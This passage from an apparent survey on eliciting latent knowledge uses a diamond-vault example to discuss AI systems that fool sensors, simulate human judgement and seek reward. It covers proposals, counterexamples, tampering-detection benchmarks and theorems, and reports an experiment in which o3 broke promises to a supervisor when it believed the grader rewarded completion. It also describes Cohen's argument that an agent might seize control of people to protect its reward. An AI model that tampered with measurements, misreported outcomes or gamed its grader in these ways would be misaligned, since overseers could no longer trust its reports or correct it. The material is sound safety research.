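The counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of both sensors and reports what a person would conclude from them. It answers correctly on the nights when the scale exposes the picture, so training doesn't penalize it, but it would still report a safe diamond if a plan fooled both sensors. According to Christiano, this need not take much more computation than simulating a person with one sensor. The AI might notice the scale, or infer where it is from what the designers have done before. It doesn't have to be sure that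 the scale exists, since it can predict what the scale would show and simulate a person seeing the result.

### Sensors in random places

Maxwell's second procedure trains a model to predict what a sensor would show from anywhere in the vault:

1. Draw six random numbers, three for a sensor's position and three for its orientation.
2. Install a sensor there and record its reading.
3. Train the model to predict this reading from the six numbers, the AI's actions and whatever other data are available.
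4. After many repetitions, ask the model what sensors in other positions would have shown, and give a person all the predicted readings.

A seventh input could specify whether the sensor records images, sound or touch. Maxwell also imagined replacing this input with a description in words, so that people could ask about sensors that nobody can build yet. One real sensor per night would then provide the equivalent of thousands.

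In training, every description belongs to a sensor that someone installed. As with policies that can tell which sensor determines their reward, a problem arises if the model can work out which sensors exist. Suppose the designers ask about a camera behind the pedestal, and the model has good evidence that no such camera is there. It might predict what the data file would contain given that somebody typed in a false description, rather than what the camera would have seen. The two predictions were always the same in training. To make the intended prediction, the model must reason about a situation it believes to be impossible, which no training example required.

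Even a correct answer about what the imaginary camera would have shown may not help. If the AI looks for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, it would have tampered with that camera too, so the correct answer would be a tampered image.

### Searching for the sensor that changes the verdict

Thousands of predicted readings are too many for a person to study. Maxwell therefore suggested searching for a *pivotal* sensor, one whose reading would change a person's verdict:

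1. Predict what a person would conclude from the ordinary sensors.
2. For each possible extra sensor, or combination of sensors, predict its readings and what the person would conclude after seeing them too.
3. Flag the plan if any addition changes the verdict from "safe" to "stolen".

For example, a pair of pressure sensors might show that a visitor left heavier than they arrived, by exactly the weight of the diamond.

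The search depends on predictions about imaginary sensors, so it has the same problems as those predictions. It can also find a sensor that changes the verdict for a bad reason, such as a misleading reading. If each of 500 candidates had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm on an honest night, the search would raise a false alarm on about 99% of honest nights. Maxwell proposed limiting the search to simple types of sensor, which lowers this risk but also rules out some sensors that might have exposed real tampering.

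Christiano raised a similar objection to letting an AI design experiments after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. The experiment could tamper with the room and create convincing signs of a problem. If this is possible whatever state the room is in, a positive result is not evidence of a problem.

Exposing real tampering can take more steps than staging false evidence of it, so a short experiment with an alarming result is not a reliable sign of tampering. Suppose that undoing 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering takes *N* steps, as in Christiano's example, and that staging false evidence in an honest room takes 200. Tampering that lasted 200 steps would take only 10 steps to expose, but tampering that lasted 3,100 steps would take 300, so the room with the most tampering would look safer than an honest one.

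### Tampering that every sensor misses

Some tampering might leave no trace that any sensor could detect. Christiano imagined an AI that secretly builds tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke a fake egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. An AI could also interfere with the equipment that people use to run experiments or record the results, with much the same effect as the delusion box. These cases are a problem only if people also see nothing suspicious in the actions that led to them.

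Another hope was to recognize hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. If an AI has a plan to make a camera show a fake diamond, a small change to that plan could make the camera show something absurd. People would notice the absurd picture and could then distrust any plan similar to the one that produced it.

This fails if small changes break the plan altogether. In an extreme example, the AI first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions would then prevent all tampering, visible or hidden.

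Christiano claims only that these failures are possible, and he did not estimate how likely they are. He also doubted that anyone had expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so one consistent story of failure was enough to reject a proposal. A method that fails only against armies of tiny machines could still be very useful to a designer choosing sensors for an existing system.

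### Penalizing the human simulator

Another approach is to leave the sensors alone and try to make training favor the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center suggested one way before the contest. The human simulator needs only the actions and the predicted video, so it should work with any predictor that forecasts the video well, whereas a direct translator has to fit the internal workings of one particular predictor. The designers could train many predictors and penalize a reporter whose answers stay consistent across them.

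The counterexample is a reporter that first tests whether it is connected to a particular predictor. If so, it simulates a person, and otherwise it gives inconsistent answers. This avoids the penalty, but the reporter is just as misleading in use. Two contest entries suggested also penalizing any reporter that would be easy to adapt to other predictors, but a human simulator with deliberately scrambled code could avoid that penalty too. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, so a preference for simple reporters wouldn't exclude it.

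In another entry, a robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the diamond, taking a second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. Very little has changed in the world since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state hardly changes. Taylor and colleagues had a similar idea for the delusion box.

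This works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. If a predictor represented the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" could change a description of a safe diamond into one of a stolen diamond, and the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem in mathematical form. They use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which, with separate symbols for chance events, decisions and rewards. In terms of the vault:

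- *Y* is whether the diamond is there;
- the sensor readings depend on *Y*;
- the AI observes some of the variables and gives an answer *D*;
- an evaluator gives a reward of 1 if *D* matches the evaluator's own best guess about *Y*, and 0 otherwise.

An answer is *truthful* if it equals *Y*, and *honest* if it equals the value of *Y* that the AI considers most probable given what it observes. An *evaluation simulator* always gives the evaluator's best guess. It is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator can also be a machine.

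The first of two results applies when the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Every AI that earns the highest possible reward is then an evaluation simulator, because an honest answer loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

The second result, Theorem 5.2, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Honest answers and the evaluator's guesses then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method selects only for the highest reward, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

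An extra sensor improves the evaluator's guesses. If the evaluator then makes no mistakes in training, the first result no longer applies, so honesty is no longer at a disadvantage. The second result still applies unless the evaluator would be right in every possible situation, including those where the AI has tampered with the new sensor.

Like Christiano's counterexamples, the theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but not how probable it is. Its assumption of indifference is also strong, since neural networks learn some rules more easily than others, and honest answering may well be among the easier ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. The result covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine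 the AI's internal computations.

### Four datasets with several measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests such methods on four new datasets of texts. Each text has several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that is withheld from the detection methods during training.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
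| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond object still in the vault after some Python code has run? | The vault's highest shine, its highest hardness, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond" | Code built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
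| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a revised version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Texts with a limited set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Programs of at most four lines |

In the trusted cases, all the measurements match the true label. The untrusted cases are more varied and include *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. In one fake positive, the code puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault, makes the vault always report high shine, and overwrites the vault's printed list of contents. A robber then removes the diamond, and all three measurements stay positive. In another, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2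 + 2. Fake positives make up between 2% and 13% of the training examples, depending on the dataset.

The score measures how well a method separates fake positives from *real positives*, in which the measurements are positive and the outcome occurred. It is the probability that the method gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen real positive than to a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

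One simple baseline trains a language model on the trusted cases alone, in the hope that it learns to recognize the outcome. The other trains it to predict the measurements in all cases, and relies on it being less confident about the fakes.

Most of the other methods start from the second baseline's model and train a probe on its internal activity. The most successful, *probing for evidence of tampering*, makes direct use of having several sensors:

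1. Collect the untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, such as a vault with the right hardness but the wrong shine.
2. Train the probe to distinguish these from trusted cases, where nothing has interfered with the measurements.
3. Apply it to untrusted cases in which all the measurements are positive.

The method assumes that failed tampering, which makes the measurements disagree, looks similar inside the model to successful tampering. This is a weaker version of the hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering.

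A *dirtiness probe* instead learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes look stranger than real positives. A third method removes the direction in the model's activity that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on trusted cases. The fourth, *exclusion fine-tuning*, trains the model to predict the combined result of the measurements, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which all of them are positive.

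### Results on the four datasets

All four methods beat both baselines on the diamonds. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the analysis. The dirtiness probe scored about 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning about 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the methods perform close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they do not. The methods worked about as well on kinds of action left out of training as on familiar ones.

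A usable detector also needs a threshold for rejecting cases. The researchers set one without true labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for the fakes and one for the real positives. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering again did best, but fell well short of the nearly perfect probe trained on true labels. Some probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, meaning they rated fakes above real positives. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but did not come close to training on true labels. On function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines.

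One likely reason for the weaker results is that disagreement between measurements is poor evidence of tampering in the last two datasets. A vault with the shine of a diamond but not the hardness has probably been tampered with, but a program that passes six tests and fails two may just have a bug. The models predicted the measurements much less accurately on those two datasets, which could also explain the weaker results.

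One variation on the stories resembled the human simulator problem. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would see signs of tampering. The best probe then stopped working. They think it learned whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether tampering had occurred. Successful tampering leaves the overseer with no evidence, so such a probe would miss the cases that matter most. Training a new model to predict the evidence, instead of probing one already trained on the measurements, restored scores of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

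### A method that needs no failed attempts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the diamonds and the stories again, with a method that doesn't require measurements in the untrusted cases. ACE trains two classifiers that share most of a network. Both must give the right answers on trusted cases, where the outcome and the measurements agree. Among the untrusted cases, ACE picks those where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. The aim is for one classifier to learn the outcome and the other to learn the measurements.

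In general, telling the two classifiers apart would then require a few true labels. Here the researchers could instead use the known fact that the diamond's presence almost always makes all the measurements positive. When the classifiers disagree, the one tracking the outcome should therefore output "no", and the researchers built this into the training.

| Method | Diamonds | Stories |
|---|---|---|
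| Probing for evidence of tampering, 2023 results | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probing for evidence of tampering, 2025 rerun | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 0.01 of the rerun | Below the rerun, well above the baselines |

Daniels and colleagues suspect that the older probe improved because of small differences in the starting model, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones. If the rerun is representative, detection on these two datasets is better than it first appeared. Because scores changed this much between two runs of the same method, small differences between methods are also hard to interpret.

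Because ACE doesn't learn from failed tampering attempts, it could be useful against a system that tampers so well that the sensors never disagree. But designers have to set a minimum for how often the outcome and the measurements differ. The researchers set it to 10%, about the true rate of fake positives, which designers would not normally know. If the minimum is too high, the method trains the classifiers to disagree about cases in which the outcome and the measurements agree. The classifiers can also come to disagree over some unrelated feature, in which case neither needs to track the outcome.

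Both studies used fixed sets of examples, so no system had a chance to adapt to the detectors. As a next step, Roger and colleagues suggested training an agent that earns more reward if it avoids detection. This would test the assumption behind their best method, because the agent would gain from tampering in ways that look different from failed attempts.

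## Why varied sensors leave the goal of reward untouched

Most of the methods so far are meant to separate the diamond goal from the camera goal. The register goal is harder to remove, because a system that aims at the reward signal itself, called a *reward-seeker*, can do well no matter what determines that signal.

The argument has three steps:

1. Training strengthens behaviour that raises the reward signal.
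2. In each environment, the reward signal is whatever number that environment's reward channel delivers.
3. A policy that makes the delivered number as high as possible therefore scores at least as well in training as any other policy.

In symbols, let *V*ₑ(π) be the average total reward that policy π receives in environment *e*, and *p*ₑ the share of training that takes place there. Training looks for a policy that maximizes

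Σₑ *p*ₑ *V*ₑ(π).

A perfectly competent reward-seeker maximizes the same sum. If it can tell the environments apart, it maximizes each term separately. The formula doesn't specify how each environment computes its rewards, so new sensors or environments may change what the best policy does, but a reward-seeker would still follow that policy.

Real reward-seekers can be wrong about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that current language models seem to make such mistakes, but that further training usually reduces them, as it does mistakes about any other target.

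### Three ways to vary the vault

Suppose that guarding the diamond always works but takes effort worth 0.1 units of reward, and that thieves always take an unguarded diamond. On some nights, the system can put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera without any effort. On all other nights, a system with any of the three goals guards the diamond and earns 0.9.

On nights with a picture, a system with the diamond goal still guards the diamond. A system with the camera goal puts up the picture, and one with the register goal does whichever of the two earns more reward. The table gives the average reward on these nights, assuming that the picture always fools the camera but never the scale or the guard.

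| What the designers vary | What fills in the register | Diamond goal | Camera goal | Register goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the images the system sees | A fixed camera | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| The sensors | The diamond itself | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The source of the reward, which the system can identify | Camera, scale or guard, equally often | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| The source of the reward, which the system cannot identify | Camera, scale or guard, equally often | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

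Changing the brightness or angle of the system's own images does not affect any number in the first row. All three goals survive training that includes no nights with a picture, but training that includes such nights favours the camera and register goals over the diamond goal.

When the sensors vary and the register follows the diamond itself, training removes the camera goal. The simulated robots and the mazes with cheese both had this kind of reward. But because the register reads 1 exactly when the diamond is safe, the diamond goal and the register goal lead to the same action every night. They earn the same reward, so more nights of training would not favor one over the other.

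To favour the diamond goal, the designers would need training to reinforce the system on a night when the diamond is safe but the register reads 0. The number driving that reinforcement would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps a second register, and a system that aims at whatever number drives its training would aim at that number.

Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader also gets high reward in distinguishing environments generally, so training does not penalize it.

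The register goal can also earn more reward than the other goal. If the system gains an arm during training that can reach the register's wiring, it can write in a 1 without guarding anything and earn 1 instead of 0.9. Keeping the wiring out of reach keeps the rewards for the two goals equal, but the goals may still lead to different behaviour after training, when the system can reach the wiring or nobody fills in the register.

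Varying the source of the reward also removes the camera goal. But as in the earlier example with three sensors, a system that can identify the source gets the most reward by faking only when the reward comes from the camera, so the register goal yields slightly more reward than the diamond goal. If the system cannot identify the source, the two goals tie again.

### Opposite worlds with identical rewards

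*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the *true reward*, which expresses what the designers want, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. In each state *s*, a corruption function *C*ₛ turns the true reward *R*(*s*) into the observed reward *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)). In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading of 1. The corruption function for the shower therefore turns every true reward into 1.

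All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and regret is measured in true reward. Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then, in the world that is worst for it, any policy has at least half the regret of the worst policy possible. The proof pairs each world with its opposite:

1. Take any world with true reward *R* and corruption *C*. Its partner has the true reward *R*⁻(*s*) = 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption function *C*⁻ₛ(*x*) = *C*ₛ(1 − *x*).
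2. The observed reward in the partner is *C*⁻ₛ(1 − *R*(*s*)) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)), the same as in the original. A policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds.
3. The true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. If a policy collects a total of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the partner.
4. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The highest total in the partner is then *t* − *m*. The policy's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the partner.
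5. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing the original world to make *M* − *m* as large as possible gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the register reads 1 every night, whether the system guards the diamond or puts up a picture of it. In one world, guarding is truly worth 1 and the picture 0. In the partner world, these values are swapped. Over 100 nights, a policy that guards on 70 has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the partner. Guarding on 50 nights gives a regret of 50 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret across the two worlds.

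The theorem also applies to varied sensors. The description of a state can include which camera is installed, whether its lens is dirty and which sensor fills in the register. Adding environments then only adds states, and the partner world reverses the true reward in all of them without changing any observations.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. An ordinary vault's partner is a world with the same observed rewards, but where the designers want thieves to take the diamond and every sensor misreports what they want. Nobody needs to take such a world seriously, but the reason for dismissing it can't come from the rewards.

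Some assumptions that look reasonable are still not enough. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that the designers guarantee correct rewards in some states, that only a few of the other *n* states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They considered two idealized agents, one that maximizes observed reward and one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. For each agent, they constructed a set of possible worlds in which its worst long-run regret is 1 − 1/*n* per step, which is 0.9 out of a possible 1 when *n* is ten.

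The agent that maximizes observed reward fails because it chooses a corrupt state with a high reading. The more careful agent takes into account that some readings are false but cannot learn which, so it settles in the state that seems best on the evidence, which is corrupt in one of the possible worlds. Both agents learn the reward of a state only while they are in it, so nothing contradicts an inflated reading. Independent feedback about that state from elsewhere can help.

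### Invariance when the label is a measurement

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also depends on a stable connection between the label and its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues note that prediction would be impossible if the label's equation could change arbitrarily.

Suppose the label is the number in the register, which comes from the camera in one environment and from the scale in another. If the vault holds no diamond but a picture of one is in front of the lens, the label is 1 in the camera environment and 0 in the scale environment. The same state of the vault leads to different labels, so the label's equation differs between the two environments.

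The diamond's presence also stops being an invariant predictor. When the diamond is there, the label is 1 in both environments. But if a picture fools the camera on 30% of the nights when the diamond is gone, the label averages 0.3 on those nights in the camera environment and 0 in the scale environment. IRM's constraint therefore rules out a representation that encodes only whether the diamond is there.

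A representation that also includes the picture and the sensor in use satisfies the invariance constraint. One rule then holds in both environments: the label is 1 if the diamond is there, or if a picture is up and the camera is in use. Switching sensors no longer changes the label's equation, because the sensor is now one of the label's causes. But the resulting invariant predictor models the measurement process. It predicts what the register will read, so it counts a picture that fools the camera as a success.

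Arjovsky and colleagues nearly make this point in their paper's closing dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that most supervised learning, including image classification, predicts human annotations from pixels. If people annotate in almost the same way in every environment, the relation between pixels and annotations is already invariant. Irma considers this good news, because it would explain why ordinary training does so well on these tasks.

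Invariance is less desirable in the vault. If everyone who sees a good glass copy on camera calls it a diamond, they will do so under any lighting and from any angle. A system that predicts their annotations will then be perfectly invariant to lighting and angle but always wrong about the copy.

Irma also mentions labels that do not come from the input, such as a tumour biopsy result when the input is the patient's X-ray. A biopsy can contradict the X-ray, much as inspecting the real diamond can contradict the camera. Irma expects that looking for invariance may help with such labels.

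### Why no negative example helps

A system that reasons about the world behind its sensors can still learn the wrong goal. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes such a system, whose trainers want it to build bridges. It learns a model of the world purely by predicting what it will observe, and a separate classifier learns which states of that model count as a finished bridge. In the training examples, people label attempts to fool the camera, such as a television playing a film of bridge-building, as negative. The classifier works on the modelled world and not on the image, so it may well reject new tricks too, because they involve no physical bridge.

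But another hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one: a situation counts if people recorded it and labelled it positive for this system. To rule this out, the designers would need to label the same example both positive and negative, which is impossible.

In the vault example, if a picture of a diamond covers the camera lens one night and the label is 0, that night counts against the goal of making the camera show a diamond, because the camera showed one and the label was still 0. No night can count in this way against the goal of getting a label of 1, because that goal is met exactly when the label is 1.

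Yudkowsky's argument about the strawberry and the button relied partly on labelling mistakes. Demski's argument works even if every label is correct, because the two hypotheses then fit the labels equally well.

Demski suggests asking people about made-up situations, including imaginary worlds in which nobody evaluates bridges. A bridge in such a world would still count, even though nobody there had labelled it. These questions could rule out the hypothesis about recorded examples, but perhaps not a broader one about what people would answer if asked. The system would also have to describe its model of the world in terms people can understand, which Demski considers a large problem in itself.

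### Whether training produces reward-seekers

These arguments show that training data cannot rule out reward-seeking, but not that training will produce it. If training ends before 2050, the data also cannot rule out the goal of guarding the diamond only until 2050, yet few people would expect a system to learn that. Which of the goals that fit the data a system learns depends on its network, the training algorithm and what it already knows.

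In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known objection to expecting AI systems to seek reward. He argued, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that the conditions for reward to become a system's goal are too narrow to apply to future systems.

The objection starts from how common algorithms such as PPO use reward. In simplified form, they change the network's weights θ after an action *a* in situation *s* by

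Δθ ∝ *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *A* measures how much better things went than expected. The gradient ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which the weights must change to make that action more likely. Reward affects the size and sign of the change, but the policy need not receive it as an input or contain any representation of it. If the system locked the doors because it recognized thieves, a high reward strengthens the connection between thieves and locking. If nothing in the network represented the register at the time, no existing tendency to aim at the register could be strengthened.

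Training also reinforces only what the system tries. Proofs that an algorithm finds the highest-reward policy usually assume that it keeps trying every action in every state, but a system that never touches the register's wiring is never rewarded for doing so. A system that already had the diamond goal and understood its training might avoid the wiring on purpose, since reward for touching it could replace that goal with another.

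The forum question also reports a reply from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms choose actions by predicting future rewards, so they aim at reward by design. Even a simple update rule can train a network that learns to plan, and such a network could plan for reward.

Language models are a harder case for Turner's objection because they have concepts of reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about the grader can therefore occur early in training, and reward can strengthen them. Turner now accepts this, but still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce systems that aim primarily at the reward signal.

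### Why an advanced agent might test its reward

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized agent that treats its observations as information about its goal. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, and a program reads it and passes it to the agent as reward. Two models explain all past rewards equally well: a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which it is the number the camera films.

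The agent can test these models of reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. The agent then aims to keep a high number in front of the camera, and the surest way to do that is to take control of anything that might interfere, including people.

The argument rests on five assumptions:

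1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for useful information.
3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. The test is cheap.
5. The agent is able to secure control of its reward.

A calculation for the vault shows how the first four fit together. Suppose the system believes with probability *p* that a picture would fool whatever fills in the register. Guarding earns 0.9 a night. A picture earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and after one failure the system goes back to guarding. With *N* nights left, trying the picture earns more on average if

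0.1 · *p* · *N* > 0.9 · (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.1, the test is worthwhile if more than 81 nights remain, and at *p* = 0.01 if more than 891 remain. If only five nights remain, the test is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 0.64. A system that plans far ahead therefore has reason to test even hypotheses it considers unlikely.

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out quickly what earns reward in each game and then act on it. This is a possible drawback of varied training, because the more the source of reward changes, the more a system gains by working out what earns reward in each environment. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect more reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, since tracking the grader works across many environments. Variation that removes the camera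 goal could therefore encourage the register goal, although no experiment has yet shown this.

The disagreement with Turner is mostly about whether trained systems resemble Cohen's agent. A system that has learned to value the diamond might discover that its reward depends on a camera, but that would give it no reason to prefer pictures. Cohen's conclusion follows only for a system that treats reward as the thing to maximize, or as its guide to what to pursue. Cohen thinks a policy could succeed at some narrow tasks without reasoning about reward at all, and he has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. But he expects ordinary progress to lead to agents that satisfy that assumption unless somebody makes a special effort to avoid this.

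### Simplicity and withheld rewards

The third assumption fails if the outcome is a much simpler explanation of the reward than the measurement is. Cohen accepts this for chess. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and a program that judges the game, so a chess agent would have no reason to test the more complex model. But a system whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

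An idealized learner might halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the diamond hypothesis takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the register hypothesis, the learner's starting odds favor the diamond hypothesis by about a million to one. These odds don't change on nights when both hypotheses predict the same label.

Suppose the diamond hypothesis allows for one random labelling error in a thousand nights. Each time the register hypothesis correctly predicts an error with near certainty, the odds in favour of the diamond fall by a factor of about a thousand, so two such errors would cancel the whole advantage. As in the strawberry example, simplicity therefore offers less protection as a system gets better at predicting errors. Real neural networks do not follow this rule exactly, and simplicity could favour the register if the system receives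 the register's number directly as an input.

Designers might also try withholding the reward when they know the measurement is wrong. The interviewers asked Cohen about putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent through some channel, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. The distal model stays the same, while the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits the rewards. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough complications of this kind could stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all.

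In the vault, varied sensors might make the camera goal less likely, but they would not affect the register goal. If pressing the button changes what the register holds, "the register reads high" is as simple and as accurate as before.

If the designers leave the register empty on some nights, those nights provide no reward signal and so do not train the system in either direction, but they can serve as a test. A system that still guards the diamond when it believes no score will be recorded is less likely to be a reward-seeker. The test is less informative if the system suspects that the result matters, for example because the designers discard systems that fail. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognized a similar test and decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

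### Evidence from a language model

To get around this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on large sets of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents did not show any model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the two copies then behave differently, each in line with its grader, their behaviour depends on what they believe about the grader.

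The researchers applied this method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
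|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Average sensitivity to the grader's preferences across 14 evaluations increased during training, while choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

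This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, and it makes reward-seeking harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly enough to include pleasing a grader for the sake of some other goal. A model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader wants the task done would not necessarily rewrite the grader's score if it could.

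## What trusted feedback adds

In the earlier experiments, varying the sensors worked when training received some feedback about the outcome through a channel that neither the system's actions nor the faulty sensor controlled. The simulated robots and the mazes had a program with access to the true state, and the racing-car network had clean copies of the recordings that the researchers had damaged. A real vault has no such program, so its designers need another source, such as a guard who opens the vault and looks. They usually can't do this every night, and the guard's report may be wrong or fail to arrive intact.

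### Reports from other states

Everitt and colleagues considered two idealized agents. Both failed because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reading against.

With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in state *s* instead receives a report *R̂*ₛ(*s*′) on the reward of a randomly drawn state *s*′, which need not be *s*. The report is blank if *s* offers no information about *s*′. The house robot that gets full reward in the shower could then ask a person in the kitchen for the true reward of standing in the shower.

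Without further assumptions, the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because every report could be wrong in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that

- corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes;
- all reports are correct in certain *safe* states, if there are any, such as a laboratory that the designers have checked;
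- at most *q* of the other states are corrupt;
- the agent can get from any state to any other.

Under these assumptions, the agent can learn every state's true reward if it can receive reports on each state either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. A report from a safe state is always right. Among reports from 2*q* + 1 different states, at most *q* are wrong, so the majority is right.

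For example, suppose the vault system has three possible states, at most one of which is corrupt. It can guard the diamond, which has a true reward of 1. It can also stand idle or hold a picture in front of the camera, each of which has a true reward of 0. Holding up the picture corrupts the reports that arrive while it is there.

| State in which the reports arrive | Report on guarding | Report on idling | Report on the picture |
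|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Idling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only the diagonal of this table, which is 1 for guarding, 0 for idling and 1 for the picture. If one of these values may be false, the agent can't tell whether the picture is worth anything. The full table settles the question because two of the three observers agree on the picture's value. With only two observers, a disagreement would be a tie. If two states could be corrupt, the guarantee would require five observers.

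Everitt and colleagues also proved that the average regret per step then approaches zero for an agent that maximizes true reward. The proof has the agent explore at random, so its bound on the time needed is very large. With ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps, though an agent that explores more sensibly should need far fewer.

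The first assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails in one place, but not for a fake that convinces everyone. If people in every room mistake a glass copy for the diamond, the majority will be wrong. A system that permanently rewires the register also exceeds the cap on *q*, because every state it visits afterwards is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues say that errors by the supervisor probably need a different analysis. The theorem also concerns an agent that treats reports as evidence about the true reward. If the designers took the vote themselves and entered the result in the register, a system with the register goal would try to win the vote.

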